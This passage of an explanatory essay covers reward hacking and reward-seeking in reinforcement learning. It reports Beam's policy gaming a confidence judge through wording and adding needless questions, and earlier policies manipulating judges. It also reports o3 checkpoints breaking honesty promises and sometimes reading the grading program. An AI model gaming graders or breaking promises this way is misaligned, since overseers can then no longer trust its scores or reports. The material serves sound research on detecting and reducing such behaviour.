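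These experiments used models that are now old and gave people little time. Better tools would help raters catch more errors, but stronger models also write answers that take longer to check. The study is most relevant to tasks where checking an answer takes far longer than reading it.

Asking raters for more detail may not solve the problem. Reflection's annotators rated nine attributes of Beam's answers, but in a statistical analysis, one general quality factor dominated the ratings and had a correlation of 0.95 with raters' overall preferences. Reflection took this as support for the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a single scale of quality. It could also mean that a rater's general impression influences every rating, including the one for correctness. The nine ratings would then contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

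### Judges and reward models

Judges inherit some of the preferences of the people and models that supplied their labels, and have weaknesses of their own. In earlier experiments, policies learned to write text that manipulated their judges into giving useless answers high scores. Beam's training produced subtler changes, which its developers corrected.

The unnecessary follow-up questions mentioned earlier began in tasks where asking was correct. In 59% of Reflection's tool-use tasks, the policy had to talk with a simulated user, who often revealed the details only when asked. These conversations averaged about 13 turns. Asking questions therefore earned much more reward in these tasks, and the policy learned to ask them in ordinary conversations too, where the user had already said everything that mattered.

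The two graders that Reflection added as a remedy changed the reward only for conversations, not for tool-use tasks. Penalizing both needless and withheld content makes sense because a policy penalized only for saying too much could avoid the penalty by saying too little.

A second change involved confidence. Reflection wanted Beam to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. At first, a judge sorted responses into five levels: confident and correct, hedged and correct, declined, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this because wording is much easier to change than knowledge.

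The replacement had three levels. A correct answer earned 1, declining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it should answer only when

$$p > 0.5$$

This reward makes it harder for a wrong answer to get partial credit through its wording. The judge also treated overly hedged answers as refusals and penalized responses that listed several possibilities.

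Beam then gave fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on questions it had known before training stayed about the same. Longer reasoning also became less harmful. Before this training, when Beam reasoned for longer about questions it had declined with little reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly. Afterwards, it answered 12% wrongly. The reward changed which questions Beam answered without teaching it new facts.

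The choice of questions also mattered. Reflection selected questions whose rollouts earned different rewards, and required at least one refusal among the responses to each difficult question. This kept the spread of rewards high, which allows larger gains according to the equation for reward gains. These questions made up only about 3% of the training mixture.

Reflection also subtracted a penalty proportional to the answer's length, because the judge that compared Beam's answers with fixed answers favored longer ones. When Beam's contest score peaked and then collapsed under the first recipe, the behaviors with the highest $g$ presumably raised the training reward but lowered the quality that the contest measured. The fixes in the later recipes changed which behaviors earned a high reward.

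Exact checks also have side effects. In one case, a policy met a formatting constraint but ignored the request. Qualities that a check doesn't test, such as tone or honesty, can stay the same or change in whatever way helps the model pass. A verifier that rewards completed tasks can even train a model to be dishonest, if breaking a promise makes a task easier to complete.

### Measuring whether a model tries to please its grader

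In all these cases, the policy could have learned a particular habit without any concept of a grader. A model may add loving goodbyes only because training reinforced answers that had them. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and producing it, which researchers call reward-seeking.

A model whose goal is to help the user behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader as long as the grader rewards helpful answers, so the two are difficult to tell apart. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behavior changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

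Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on artificial documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and that users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half about the grader and half about users.

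Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\,R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare common features with rare ones.

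The test requires the two parties to want different things. In early tests, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one party, and models assumed that the others agreed with it. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, so it adopted the style. A model whose goal is to help users could likewise follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

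Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognized such prompts as tests. Some sided with the users because they thought the evaluators would reward that. To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

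They then applied the method to checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

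| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had been taught the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. After being taught that the grader rewarded finished tasks, it broke the promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before reading any documents. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior much more.

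The same trend appeared in coding style, where no choice is right or wrong. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When neither party to the conflict was the grader, the gap changed little. This is good evidence that training increased the grader's influence in particular, not the model's willingness to follow any instruction it had read. The strength of the trend varied considerably between sets of tasks.

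Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after other researchers trained it to hack its rewards. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, so rewarding hacks in one set of tasks seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These results warrant caution because the documents could have favored the grader in some way the researchers didn't control, and models didn't always recall the new beliefs during a task. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so the results describe what this kind of reinforcement learning produces by itself.

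In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently applied the method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the finding. Olmo's training may have been too short, or the model not capable enough, to produce reward-seeking. The effect may also depend on details of OpenAI's training. One null result can't decide between these explanations, but it shows that training with exact checks doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

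### Does mixing channels remove reward hacking?

Combining channels removes some hacks. Adding a judge to a code check stopped Beam from sidestepping requests, and the two penalty graders reduced its unnecessary questions. In the growth equation, a second scorer can make a hack's selective advantage negative. A trick that fools one channel must also fool all the others, which should get harder as channels are added, as long as they don't share a blind spot.

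In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, a new channel diluted an older one that had been suppressing sycophancy. So the number of channels matters less than whether any of them penalizes the behavior strongly enough after the rewards are combined. A gate or veto would have protected the older signal better than a sum, but only if it could reliably recognize sycophancy.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

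A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a batch of fixed size is split equally among ten kinds of task. Only a tenth of the rollouts update a trick that works on one kind of task, while all of them update the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. If both start out equally common and earn the same extra reward, the trick needs ten times as many batches to become as common as the strategy.

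An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy model of this competition. A policy seeks reward explicitly in a share $p$ of its rollouts and otherwise relies on habits specific to the task. With $S$ as the average reward when it seeks reward and $s$ as the average reward when it doesn't, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = pS + (1-p)s$$

Reward-seeking spreads while $S$ is greater than $s$. But training also improves the local habits, which raises $s$ and can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. If progress in reward-seeking carries over between tasks and progress in local habits doesn't, each new kind of task gives reward-seeking a further advantage. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to become common. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where it becomes common and those where it doesn't is roughly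 a straight line.

The result assumes that the model can infer what is rewarded, that reward-seeking earns more at the outset, and that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as other skills. Readers of the essay pointed out that many useful skills transfer too. Arithmetic, for example, helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Habits suited to a particular task might also be easier to learn or need less reasoning. More varied training could then make the model better at the tasks without making it any more likely to try to please the grader.

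Using several feedback channels could make reward-seeking harder in one respect, because the policy can't tailor an answer to its grader without knowing which grader will score it. But the policy can often infer the grader from the task, since a programming problem probably comes with a test suite and a request for advice probably goes to a judge. Højmark and colleagues found that checkpoints of o3 sometimes searched for the grading program and read it.

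Højmark and colleagues also argue that broader training won't reliably remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. The usual remedy for a bad shortcut is to add tasks where the shortcut fails. But a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards earns full reward on the new tasks too, so training has nothing to penalize. Punishing a misbehavior may only teach such a model that this grader penalizes it. The reward-seeking would then show where no grader is present, or where the grader can't tell good work from work that looks good.

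Good behavior also appears to spread between tasks. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as acknowledging uncertainty and staying open to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the improvement carried over to other areas. This suggests that a feedback channel for honesty or fairness can improve behavior beyond the cases it scores. However, a model that had learned to please graders would also do well on most tests of good behavior, so it would be useful to add contrastive documents to those tests.

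None of these studies varied the number of feedback channels while keeping the tasks, compute and starting model the same. The claim that mixing channels encourages reward-seeking is therefore extrapolated from results about longer or more varied training. The evidence that mixing removes particular hacks is more direct, but it comes from hacks the developers had already noticed.

A team can also keep the feedback channels separate. Reflection trained two versions of Beam from the same starting model, one on programming, mathematics and other tasks with mostly checkable results, and the other on conversation, safety and instruction following, using feedback from a mixture of judges, rubrics and code checks. A third model then learned from both by matching their word-by-word probabilities on answers it had written itself, with no further reward.

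On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, the first teacher scored 0.2 and the second 10.7. The teachers had different fine-tuning examples as well as different rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to the feedback channels alone. The merged model scored 11.3 and kept nearly all of the first teacher's ability in mathematics, scoring 96.9% on the AIME 2026 competition compared with that teacher's 97.3%.

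Reflection worried that the merged model might behave like one teacher or the other depending on what a prompt resembled, so it tested the model on difficult reasoning problems placed inside ordinary conversations. The model reasoned about as well as before, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format. It also needed stronger signs of a conversation to behave like the second teacher.
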